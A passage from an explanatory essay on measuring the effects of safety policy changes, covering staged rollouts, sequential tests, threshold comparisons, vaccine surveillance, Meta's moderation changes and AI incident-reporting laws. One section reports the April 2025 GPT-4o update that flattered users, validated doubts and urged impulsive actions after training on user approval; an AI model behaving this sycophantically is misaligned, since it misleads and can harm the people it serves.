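The difference may also be noise. Even the most efficient estimate of the slope from ten scores has a standard error of about a third. That error alone puts the old rule's forecast anywhere from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 260, a range that includes the new rule's forecast. Using the same queries for both rules should cancel some of the error, because many of the riskiest queries will be the same under both. The company could also resample the queries many times and refit both lines to see how often the difference disappears.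 But a new rule can create a cluster that the sample lacks, and resampling can't add it. For example, a rule that newly permits a topic might be safe for nearly every query but fail badly on one unusual kind. The comparison also leaves out any change in what people ask once the rule is in force.

Even if the forecast is right, the extra 200 bad replies a week are only a proxy for harm. Some of the riskiest queries may come from people testing the filter, and one person may receive many of the bad replies. If 1 in 100 of the extra replies led to a severe outcome that a good reply would have averted, the new rule would cause two more severe outcomes a week. If only 1 in 100,000 did, the rule would cause about one more every ten years. We can't tell from the shape of the tail which rate is closer to the truth.

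## Fourth view: only a controlled rollout shows the effect

Re-scoring, replay and extrapolation all rely on messages that people wrote under the old rule. Advocates of experiments object that those messages can't show what people will do under the new one. They would give the new rule to a random group of users, keep a second random group under the old rule, and compare what happens to each:

effect = (rate of the outcome among exposed users) − (rate among unexposed users)

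Because assignment to groups is random, other causes of the outcome, such as illness or the time of year, tend to balance out in large groups. The remaining difference between the groups includes the mechanical effect, the behavioural response and any unforeseen side effects. This difference measures the product r × Δs × q directly, so no one has to estimate q.

This is a strong argument, but it applies only to outcomes that the company records in both groups and that happen often enough to compare. It also holds only if the way the company treats one user doesn't affect another.

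### Exposing users in stages

A staged rollout makes this comparison while the change reaches a growing share of users. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes Uber's system for doing this. An engineer adds a switch that can turn the change on or off for each user. In the paper's example, the change reaches 1% of users on the first day, then 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% on the following days. Until the last stage, a control group of equal size keeps the old version, and analysts exclude everyone else from the comparison.

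The equal sizes guard against Simpson's paradox, in which a difference appears in the pooled data but not in any single day's data. Suppose acute-risk conversations are more common at weekends. If the exposed group grew on a Saturday and the control group didn't, a larger share of the exposed group's data would come from the weekend, and the new rule would look harmful even if it did nothing.

Before the launch, the team chooses its metrics and the smallest deterioration it wants to detect. If a metric gets significantly worse, the developers or the system can turn the change off for everyone. Otherwise the rollout expands to more users after a fixed time, when there are enough data to detect the chosen deterioration, or when a running estimate of the risk is low enough. A fixed time is a poor choice for a safety policy change, because a day with no sign of harm at 1% of users may only mean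 that few people in danger were exposed.

Once the change reaches everyone, no control group remains unless the company keeps a holdout, a small random group that stays under the old rule for months. A holdout can reveal slow effects, such as growing dependence on a chatbot. An estimate from comparing a 1% holdout with the other 99% of users also has about half the variance of one from comparing two 1% groups, because the 99% group adds almost no noise.

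### Checking the data repeatedly

Anyone running a risky rollout will want to look at the results every hour, but ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single look. If an analyst checks a test with a 5% false-alarm rate at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the false-alarm rate rises to about 19%. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) report that Netflix developers checked repeatedly, hoping to catch faults early.

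Sequential tests solve this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, define p-values that remain valid whenever the user decides to stop. Zhao and colleagues use a confidence interval based on the same idea:

d ± √{ [V(V + τ) / τ] × [−2 ln α + ln((V + τ) / V)] }

Here d is the measured difference between the groups, V is its variance and α is the permitted false-alarm rate. The analyst sets τ in advance, based on how large the effect might plausibly be. With α at 5% and τ between 5 and 100 times V, the interval extends 3.0 to 3.3 standard errors on each side, compared with 1.96 if the company checks the data only once. The company can check as often as it likes, but it needs about two and a half times as much data to get the same precision as a single check.

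The formula also assumes that observations are independent, but messages from the same person are not. Zhao and colleagues correct for this by dividing users into groups and measuring how much the average changes when they leave out each group in turn. They tested the correction on a week of real data with no true difference, checking the results every hour, and the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

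Averages can also hide harm. A chatbot's average rating could rise while its worst conversations got worse. Similarly, a fault at Netflix can leave the average video start time unchanged while making very long waits more common, so Lindon and colleagues compare the whole distribution of start times. The simplest version of their method, designed for checking the results only once, would miss a shift affecting fewer than about 1 in 1,000 users, even with 10 million users in each group. In the invented example, only 1 in 1,000 users are in acute-risk conversations, so the company would have to measure them separately.

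### What a 1% rollout can detect

Suppose the company in the example raises the threshold for 1% of its users, or 10 million people, and keeps a control group of the same size. At the base rate used earlier, 20 people in each group die by suicide in an average week.

The analyst can make the comparison more precise by counting only users who have scored between 0.8 and 0.9, because the two rules treat a user identically until that first happens. In the exposed group, these users are the same 1% of the band as in the earlier randomised trial, so the forecast is again 0.5 to 52 extra deaths a year. Suppose nine people a year from this band die under the old rule.

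| Invented example, 10 million users per group | Expected under the old rule | Smallest rise the trial would probably detect | Forecast rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with an acute-risk conversation, one week | 10,000 | 400 | Unknown |
| Deaths among all users, one year | 1,040 | 130 | 0.5 to 52 |
| Deaths among users scoring 0.8 to 0.9, one year | 9 | 16 | 0.5 to 52 |

The third column uses an 80% chance of detection and a single look. A 4% change in the number of acute-risk conversations would be visible within a week. In an analysis of all users, even the highest number of deaths forecast would probably go undetected for a year. Restricting the analysis to the band makes detection much faster. The trial would then probably detect the harm within a year if q were above about 1 in 3,000, and within about three months if it were 1 in 1,000. If q were 1 in 100,000, detection would take more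 than 500 years.

If nine people died in each group, the company could rule out more than about 16 extra deaths a week at full scale, but that would not show that the change was safe. The comparison also requires that the company be equally likely to learn of a death in either group. If the company had retrained the model, it could not restrict the analysis to one band.

A small trial may also fail to measure common outcomes precisely. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a trial that gave 5% of eligible users a new version of a conversational assistant, with about 1,300 people in each group. Replies offering to connect the user to a human fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, as replayed conversations had suggested they would. The share of users who solved their problem without help rose by 5.1 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 2-point fall to a 12-point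 rise, too wide to show whether the new version helped more users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A controlled test can also precisely measure the wrong outcome. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this happening with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

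OpenAI first ran offline tests of the model's abilities and personality. Its safety tests focused mostly on malicious users but also covered questions about suicide. Expert staff tried the model, and a small number of users received it in an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions. The offline results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model.

Some of the expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement, and none of the tests required for launch measured it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and keep them talking. The same version had done best in the A/B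 tests, where users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI followed these results rather than the testers' impressions and launched the model.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Staff monitored early use over the following two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night, they changed its standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million and acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

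The A/B test measured approval, through ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. Training had also rewarded approval, so the test mostly confirmed that the training had worked. A larger test would only have measured approval more precisely. Approval and harm can rise together. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments in which people exposed to sycophantic AI were less likely to say they should apologise or change their behaviour, but more likely to say they would use the chatbot again.

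An experimenter could fairly reply that randomisation worked and the company chose the wrong metric. If 5% of the old model's replies were sycophantic and 10% of the new one's were, grading about 500 replies from each group would probably have revealed the difference. But someone had to think of grading for sycophancy, and the best clue came from people who had talked to the model. Users in a rollout experience everything the change does, but the company sees only the effects it measures.

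The fast rollout made matters worse because the update had reached everyone before the two days of monitoring began. The previous version was also a poor baseline because, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. A randomised comparison shows whether a new version is better or worse than the old one, but both may be unsafe.

OpenAI then committed to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem comes from proxy measurements or testers' impressions. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an early phase for some updates in which volunteers would try the model and give feedback.

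### Rollouts of safety features with published results

AI companies have published little evidence from controlled rollouts. OpenAI estimates that poor replies about suicide fell by 65% and attributes the fall to safeguards it introduced in 2025, but it describes no randomised control group. Its results for safety summaries, introduced in May 2026, come from internal tests. More detailed field evidence comes from social media and search.

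Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, report two randomised trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. The first filter, released in five waves in 2022, acted on a comment only after someone had reported it, and cut views of offensive comments by 12%. The second, launched in November 2023, scored posts and comments as soon as they appeared and hid those at or above 0.70 on a toxicity scale. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, but people visited and posted about as much as before and wrote no fewer offensive posts. Results were similar for 40,000 users followed for 200 days.

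The trials are good evidence that the filters did not drive people away, but weaker evidence about offensive posting, because it was so rare. The researchers could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 standard deviations, which is roughly half the average for offensive comments in the second trial. Nextdoor also randomised the people who saw the content, so an author's offensive post disappeared only for readers in the test group. The trials therefore can't show how authors would react if they lost their whole audience.

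Google changed its rule country by country, without randomising. Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, studied a revised warning that puts more emphasis on consequences and on therapy. It launched in 11 regions on February 12, 2025. The researchers compared the change in nine of these countries with the change over the same period in five countries that had no such warning, a method called difference-in-differences:

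effect = (after − before, changed countries) − (after − before, comparison countries)

Repeat searches in the same session fell by 3.8 percentage points relative to the comparison countries, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 5.0. This estimate is right only if repeat searches would have changed by the same amount in both groups of countries without the launch. The groups' trends had not diverged significantly before the launch, but the researchers had less than four weeks of earlier data. In the fifth and sixth weeks after the launch, an arrest in Denmark and a police operation in Austria probably led many people to search Google once out of curiosity, which disturbed the comparison. If Google had randomised users within each country, the news would have affected both groups of users alike.

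### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

Where randomising is unacceptable, researchers can compare people just below and just above an existing threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. If the threshold is 0.8, people who score 0.799 and 0.801 are nearly alike, but the system intervenes only with the second group. If later outcomes change abruptly at the threshold, the intervention is the likely cause.

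Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million Facebook comments from June to August 2022. Facebook's classifier for violence and incitement has two thresholds. Facebook hides comments that score above the lower threshold unless the reader changes a setting. It deletes comments that score above the higher one and warns the people who wrote them. The researchers took the first comment in each thread, or by each user, that scored within 0.05 of a threshold. They compared what followed comments just above the threshold with what followed comments just below it, giving the most weight to the closest scores.

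The score doesn't fully determine what happens, because a user's report can lead to the removal of a low-scoring comment and other systems can spare a high-scoring one. The researchers therefore calculated

effect = (jump in the later outcome) / (jump in the share of comments deleted)

If the share of comments deleted rose by 50 percentage points at the threshold and later violations fell by 0.05 per user, each deletion would prevent 0.1 violations.

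In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, a deletion led to 0.95 fewer later interventions by Facebook (95% interval 0.30 to 1.59), compared with an average of 1.5 interventions in threads just below the threshold. Longer threads showed no significant effect, but the estimates for them were very imprecise. After a deletion, first-time offenders had 0.12 fewer interventions in the following week, compared with an average of 0.23 just below the threshold. That reduction lasted at least four weeks. They also commented less, but that effect faded. Hiding comments had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. Some of the improvement after deletions may be evasion, because the researchers counted only violations that Facebook acted on, and users may have learned to word things differently to avoid detection.

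When the researchers left out the original author's later comments, the effect in shorter threads was nearly as large, at 0.88, so other participants behaved better too. In a randomised trial on a social network, if exposed and unexposed users share a thread, the control group receives part of the treatment, and the trial will probably understate the effect. To avoid this, the company would have to randomise whole threads or communities.

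These results hold only near the thresholds Facebook was using. Far above the deletion threshold, Facebook left up few comparable comments, and a comment there may be an explicit threat whose author responds differently to a warning. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that hiding might have a stronger effect at a different threshold, and that they could compare deletion only with hiding, not with doing nothing. In the invented example, the method would show the banner's effect on people who score about 0.80. This would help a company that wants to move the threshold to 0.81, but people who score close to 0.90 may be in much greater danger.

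One large advantage of the method over a 1% trial is that it uses all of the company's traffic. In the example, 2.9 million users a week score between 0.80 and 0.85, and 45,000 of them are at risk. Suppose ten of these users die each week despite the banner. If q is 1 in 1,000, a similar group just below the threshold would have about 55 deaths a week, and the company could see the difference within weeks. If q is 1 in 100,000, the comparison would take at least 15 years. A company that could link accounts to death records could therefore look for a high q without changing anyone's treatment.

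### The ethics of a control group

One objection to a randomised trial is that it leaves some people without protection. If the policy covers threats of violence, those people include potential victims who may never have used the service, so a user's consent wouldn't cover them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues add that malicious users could exploit the randomisation to post harmful content.

A safeguard that sounds sensible can do harm. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) reports a trial with 18,882 American outpatients who had frequent suicidal thoughts. Some received usual care alone, and others were also offered one of the two programmes, delivered mainly through online messages. Over 18 months, 540 patients harmed themselves, and 45 of them died. The risk of self-harm was 29% higher in the group offered brief online skills training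 than in the group with usual care alone (97.5% confidence interval 2% to 64%). Care management made no significant difference. Without a control group, the clinics might well have adopted the training as a safety measure. Deaths were so rare, even in this high-risk population, that the main comparison had to combine them with non-fatal self-harm.

The trial's protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, also describes one way to handle consent. Researchers assigned eligible patients automatically from their health records. They offered some patients extra help and did not contact the control group, which continued with usual care. The control group lost nothing it already had, as would be true in a test that showed a banner to some people just below the threshold. A company can't defend removing a safeguard on that basis. It could hardly ask people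 in a crisis to agree to go without a helpline banner, and asking would itself be an intervention.

Outside medicine, companies often run such tests without asking anyone's permission. Nextdoor designed and built its own filters, and the university ethics board approved the two studies in May 2023 and October 2024, months after each trial had begun. The board was presumably reviewing the academics' use of the data. If so, its approval doesn't show whether the rollout itself was acceptable.

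Experimenters reply that launching an untested change is also an experiment, one that exposes everyone and has no control group. The users who received the sycophantic GPT-4o had not consented to it either. As with the 1% trial discussed earlier, this argument supports testing a change before launch but doesn't justify removing a safeguard the company could keep. The argument is also weaker when a trial is too small to detect the severe outcome, because the people exposed then bear a risk without producing the knowledge meant to justify it.

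Some trials avoid the problem by giving everyone a safeguard and randomising only its form. Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, tested nine warnings on Ahmia, a dark web search engine. Every search for a banned term still led to a warning and a link to an anonymous self-help programme. All eight persuasive messages drew more clicks on the link than the neutral one, and a message about harm to children drew the most. Overall, the click rate rose from 8.73% before the campaign to 15.67% during it, though a new layout that put the link first may explain part of the rise. A chatbot company could compare two versions of its helpline banner in the same way. It would learn which version leads more people to seek help, but not how many people would come to harm if a higher threshold meant they saw no banner.

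## Fifth view: watch for harm after release, as drug regulators do

Drug regulators have long accepted that trials are too small to reveal the rarest harms. They approve a medicine on evidence from a few thousand patients, though millions may take it. They then rely on post-market surveillance, the systematic monitoring for harm after a product or rule is in general use. Some people would handle safety policy changes the same way. They argue that companies can't foresee every harm, so they should focus on noticing harm quickly and be ready to undo the change.

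A software change is easier to reverse than a vaccination. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o once it had decided to, while a vaccine recall can't help the infants who have already had a dose. Finding the harm takes much longer than restoring an earlier version, and most drug safety methods deal with that problem.

### Spontaneous reports

The simplest method is to collect reports from anyone who suspects a product did harm. For vaccines in the United States, these reports go to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the Food and Drug Administration runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Doctors, parents and patients may report, and manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* cautions that many events that follow a vaccination have other causes,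 but the reports can still give the first clue to a problem.

Analysts can't calculate a risk from such reports, because they don't know how many cases went unreported. They can compare products with one another, using the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports that link the product to the event of interest, and b is the number that link it to anything else. c and d are the same counts for all other products. Suppose 20 of 400 reports about a new vaccine mention a bowel obstruction (5%), compared with 100 of 20,000 reports about other vaccines (0.5%). The ratio is 10. A common screen, which British researchers proposed in 2001, flags a product and event for a closer look when a is at least 3, the ratio is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4.

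The ratio can change even if the risk stays the same. If news coverage prompted 20 more parents to report old cases of bowel obstruction, the ratio would rise from 10 to 19. If instead the vaccine also caused many fevers, and doctors reported 1,600 of them, bowel obstructions would make up only 1% of the vaccine's reports and the ratio would fall to 2.

### Linked records and the maxSPRT

Active surveillance avoids the reporting problem by searching medical records for cases. A health insurer that runs its own hospitals has records of which children received a vaccine, when they received it, and which of them later came in with a bowel obstruction. Its analysts can calculate how many cases to expect by chance and compare that with the number they find.

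They want to make this comparison every week, which raises the false-alarm problem described earlier for rollouts. Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed a sequential test for vaccine monitoring, the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT. It assumes that cases arrive independently, so their number follows a Poisson distribution. If u cases are expected and c occur, the test compares how probable c would be at the normal rate with how probable it would be at the rate that fits the data best, which is c/u times normal. The logarithm of the ratio between those probabilities is

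LLR = c × ln(c/u) − (c − u)

When c is no larger than u, analysts set the LLR to zero, because they are looking only for increases. For 8 events observed against 2 expected,

LLR = 8 × ln 4 − 6 = 11.09 − 6 ≈ 5.1

So the data are about 160 times as probable at four times the normal rate as at the normal rate. Analysts raise an alarm when the LLR passes a limit they set in advance, based on how long they plan to watch. If they plan to watch until 10 events would be expected at the normal rate, a limit of about 3.5 keeps the risk of any false alarm at 5%. If the 8 events had arrived at a steady pace, the sixth would have triggered the alarm.

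The expected number of cases matters as much as the observed count. Contemporary Pediatrics' *monovalent rotavirus vaccine elevates intussusception risk* summarises a study that compared intussusception rates after two vaccines with historical rates. Six cases within a week of one vaccine were 8.4 times the background rate, while eight cases after the other were only 1.1 times that rate. These ratios imply about 0.7 and 7.3 expected cases, which give LLRs of about 7.5 and 0.03.

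### RotaShield

Vaccine surveillance had its best-known success with RotaShield, which US regulators licensed on August 31, 1998. The vaccine protected infants against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea. In trials of RotaShield and similar candidate vaccines, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants given a placebo developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another and blocks it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the manufacturer listed intussusception as a possible side effect and CDC's advisers asked for monitoring.

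The trials were too small to reliably detect the risk. CDC later put it at one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants. About 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself before licensing, so at that rate there was a 25% to 50% chance that the vaccine had caused no cases among them.

By July 7, 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* compares the reports with chance. Infants in New York had been going to hospital with the condition at a rate of 51 per 100,000 a year. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and the week after each dose adds up to some 28,800 infant-years:

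28,800 × 51 / 100,000 ≈ 15 expected cases

Among infants vaccinated before June, doctors and parents had reported 11 cases that began within that week. By this count there was no excess, and the maxSPRT would have given an LLR of zero.

This did not reassure CDC, because doctors report only some of the cases they see. The timing was also suspicious, since 12 of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose and 13 after their first dose. But doctors are probably more likely to report an illness that starts soon after a vaccination, so CDC turned to two sources that did not depend on doctors suspecting the vaccine. At Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, where 9,802 infants had received the vaccine, the rate in the week after a dose was 5.7 times that in unvaccinated infants. That figure was based on a single case, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 50. In Minnesota, five vaccinated infants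 had developed the condition, three of them within a week.

Neither result was significant. Pooled, they include four cases in the week after a dose, against about 0.7 expected at New York's rate. That gives an LLR of about 3.7, just over the limit of 3.5. Nobody ran that test at the time, and pooling the two results after seeing them overstates the evidence. But it shows that four fully counted cases were much more informative than 15 reports.

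CDC recommended postponing the vaccine while it investigated. It acted on inconclusive evidence partly because waiting would do little harm, since rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country and more data would arrive before then. The investigation confirmed the link. *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* puts the rate of intussusception 3 to 14 days after a first dose at 29 times normal, and estimates one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999, and CDC's advisers withdrew their recommendation on October 22.

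Its successors had to pass much larger trials. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the RotaTeq trial, which enrolled about 70,000 infants in 11 countries over four years. Staff contacted each family 7, 14 and 42 days after every dose, and completed the safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants. An independent board learned which group each confirmed case belonged to as soon as it occurred. If the vaccine had no effect, each case would have been equally likely to come from either group, so the board could stop the trial if the split became too uneven, such as six cases among vaccinated infants and none on placebo.

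In simulations, a safe vaccine had a 6% chance of being stopped by mistake, and one as risky as RotaShield had an 85% to 91% chance of being caught. To pass at the end, the vaccine also needed a relative risk with a 95% upper limit of 10 or less. That is a loose requirement, but the researchers expected only about eight cases among the first 60,000 infants, and they had to enrol another 10,000 before the result met it.

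RotaTeq passed its trial, but a smaller risk appeared in general use. Live Science's *Rotavirus Vaccine Linked to Serious Intestinal Disorder in Infants* reports on a study of 1.2 million doses that found about 15 extra cases of the disorder per million vaccinated infants. At that rate, about half an extra case would be expected among the 35,000 infants who received RotaTeq in the trial. Experts judged that the benefits outweighed the risk, and doctors kept using the vaccine.

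That strongly supports surveillance, since even one of the largest vaccine trials ever run could not have found a risk this small. But withdrawing a product can also do harm. CDC estimated in 1999 that rotavirus killed 600,000 young children a year worldwide, and *Rotavirus Vaccines* reports that new vaccines took eight more years of research to reach licensing. A company that reverses a rule at the first warning may likewise bring back the false alarms and mistaken removals that the rule was meant to reduce.

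### Meta's higher thresholds

Meta provides the best public test of whether this approach works for online platforms. In January 2025 it announced that its automated filters would focus on illegal content and severe violations, that it would mostly wait for a user's report before acting on lesser violations, and that it would require more confidence before removing anything. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged the trade-off, saying "we're going to catch less bad stuff". The company has since published regular measurements of both sides of that trade-off.

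According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company raised the thresholds of its automated systems, turned off some that made too many mistakes, and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. Mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. Prevalence, the share of views that went to violating content, stayed about the same for most categories, but two rose on Facebook. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in sharing in March. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to more sharing and partly to its work on reducing mistakes.

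The increases are small in absolute terms, about one extra view in 10,000 for bullying and 2.5 in 10,000 for violent content, but in relative terms they are about 15% and 40%. In August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed a further rise in violent content on Facebook to the changes it had made to reduce mistakes, and said the company had taken steps to limit it. Surveillance should work this way, with a company measuring a proxy after it loosens a rule, accepting when the change is responsible for an increase, and adjusting.

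Later figures are much harder to interpret.

| Period | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| January–March 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing; work to reduce mistakes |
| April–June 2025 | Increased | Work to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely reviewer training and labelling |
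| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Measured prevalence roughly tripled in 18 months, but users did not necessarily see three times as much violent content. Meta estimates prevalence by having reviewers label a sample. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's increases largely to better training and new review procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) explains that better training had also raised measured violent content that quarter, before the policy change. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that Meta would use AI to help measure prevalence in later reports, so the newest figures, in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), may also differ from the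 earlier ones in method.

Meta could separate the two effects by having today's reviewers relabel part of its 2024 sample. If they found violent content in 0.13% of the old sample, where the original reviewers had found 0.065%, the new labelling alone would account for a doubling. Meta may have done this internally, but its summaries don't include the comparison, so we can't tell how much of the increase since 2024 comes from the higher thresholds.

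The fall in mistakes is also weaker evidence of better accuracy than it seems, because a company that removes half as much content will make about half as many wrong removals at the same accuracy. In December 2024, Meta estimated that 10% to 20% of its removals might be mistakes. Its first global figures, for the third quarter of 2025, put the share of correct removals above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was still wrong. The two estimates may not cover the same content, but they suggest that much of the improvement came from removing less.

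### An outside count of threats

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter moderation, reached a far more alarming conclusion. It studied nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) reports that abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) adds that total comments in the sample also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. The abusive share therefore rose from about 1.1% to 1.4%, a much smaller increase than in the raw count.

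| Comments on the 100 politicians | Six months before | Six months after | Increase in number | Increase as a share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2× | 1.7× |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3× | 1.7× |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5× | None |
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 3.3× | 1.3× |

The number of threats against the politicians quadrupled, and that number is what matters to them. The share of comments that were threats better measures the effect of the new moderation rules, because Meta had also begun recommending more political content, which probably brought in many of the extra comments. Events may explain part of the remaining increase, since a new president took office two weeks after the announcement. A study by the Anti-Defamation League has the same difficulty. The Jerusalem Post reports that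 both hateful and harmless comments on the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress increased sharply from February 4, 2025.

Ynet reports that the AI models used to classify the comments were about 79% accurate. This probably means that 79% of the flagged comments were correctly flagged. If the models had been wrong about 21% of all comments, they would have made more than a million errors, far more than the number of comments they flagged. Classification errors needn't distort the comparison if they were equally common in both periods.

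According to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025. Both findings could be correct, because several thousand extra threats against 100 people would not visibly change an average over everything Facebook's users see. A company that monitors only the average can miss a large increase in danger to a small group, so it should choose which groups to track before it changes the rule.

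Neither side measured attacks. Meta's violent and graphic category consists largely of disturbing images, and the company tracks threats separately. Ynet's article lists several recent attacks on American politicians, but it doesn't compare them with another period or show any connection between the attackers and Facebook's rules.

### What AI companies disclose

AI companies publish much less than Meta. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) examines an October 30 post in which OpenAI disclosed how many cases it had reported to the police or other authorities between July and September. OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. It did not disclose the figure for any earlier quarter, how many users or conversations were behind the referrals, which countries were involved, or how many referrals led to charges.

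With 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 referrals is about one for every 6 million users. A rise to 400 could come from more plots, a better classifier or a lower threshold for calling the police. The count also omits people whom reviewers considered and decided not to refer, which was the issue after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

As evidence, OpenAI linked to news reports of two cases. In one, Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack officers. A court case may establish whether he meant it, but not whether he would have carried out the plans. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

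OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, beginning early in 2027 with an edition covering July to December 2026. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) says the company announced the report together with new rules, under which ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past attacks and can end conversations that fixate on violence. The report would be a good place to measure the effect of those rules, but their rollout was to begin only in the weeks after the announcement, so the first edition will cover at most about two months under them. OpenAI has not committed to publishing any particular figure. Its regular disclosures, in *Trust & transparency*, include the number of reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation between January and June 2026 (126,597), but again not a rate.

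AI's closest equivalent to VAERS is a set of public incident databases, which draw mostly on press reports. One entry in a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, is *Meta's AI Moderation Rollback Leads to Surge in Online Abuse* (2026), an AI-generated summary that the OECD says should not be taken as its official view. It treats the tripling of abusive comments as evidence that Meta's change caused harm. Like a report to VAERS, such an entry is a reason to investigate. Calculating a reporting ratio from these databases would be risky, because journalists write far more about ChatGPT and Facebook than about their smaller rivals.

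### Legal duties to monitor and report

Drug companies must report suspected side effects by law. Similar duties for AI are new, and several have not started yet.

| Law | What companies must do | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, for the most capable general-purpose models | Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
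| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73, for high-risk systems | Run a monitoring plan and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Originally due in August 2026; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 for most systems |
| California SB 53, for developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
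| California SB 243, for companion chatbots | Report each year how often the chatbot referred users to crisis services | Law in effect since January 2026; reports start in July 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, for developers of frontier models | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |

Article 55 is the most relevant to chatbots because the EU's high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring and does not normally include general-purpose assistants. Under the Act, serious incidents include those that lead "directly or indirectly" to a death or serious harm to health. A suicide could qualify, but the company would first have to learn of it and have grounds to think its model contributed.

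California's SB 53 is narrower. Its critical incidents include a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. One person's death after a conversation with a chatbot would not normally count. SB 243 directly addresses suicide, but the figure it requires companies to report depends on each company's own threshold, so a company that raised its threshold would appear to have fewer users in crisis.

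None of these laws creates anything like Kaiser's records. They require companies to report incidents they know about, which is the weaker half of drug surveillance. Several also impose a separate duty to assess risks before launch.

### Denominators, linked outcomes and an unexposed group

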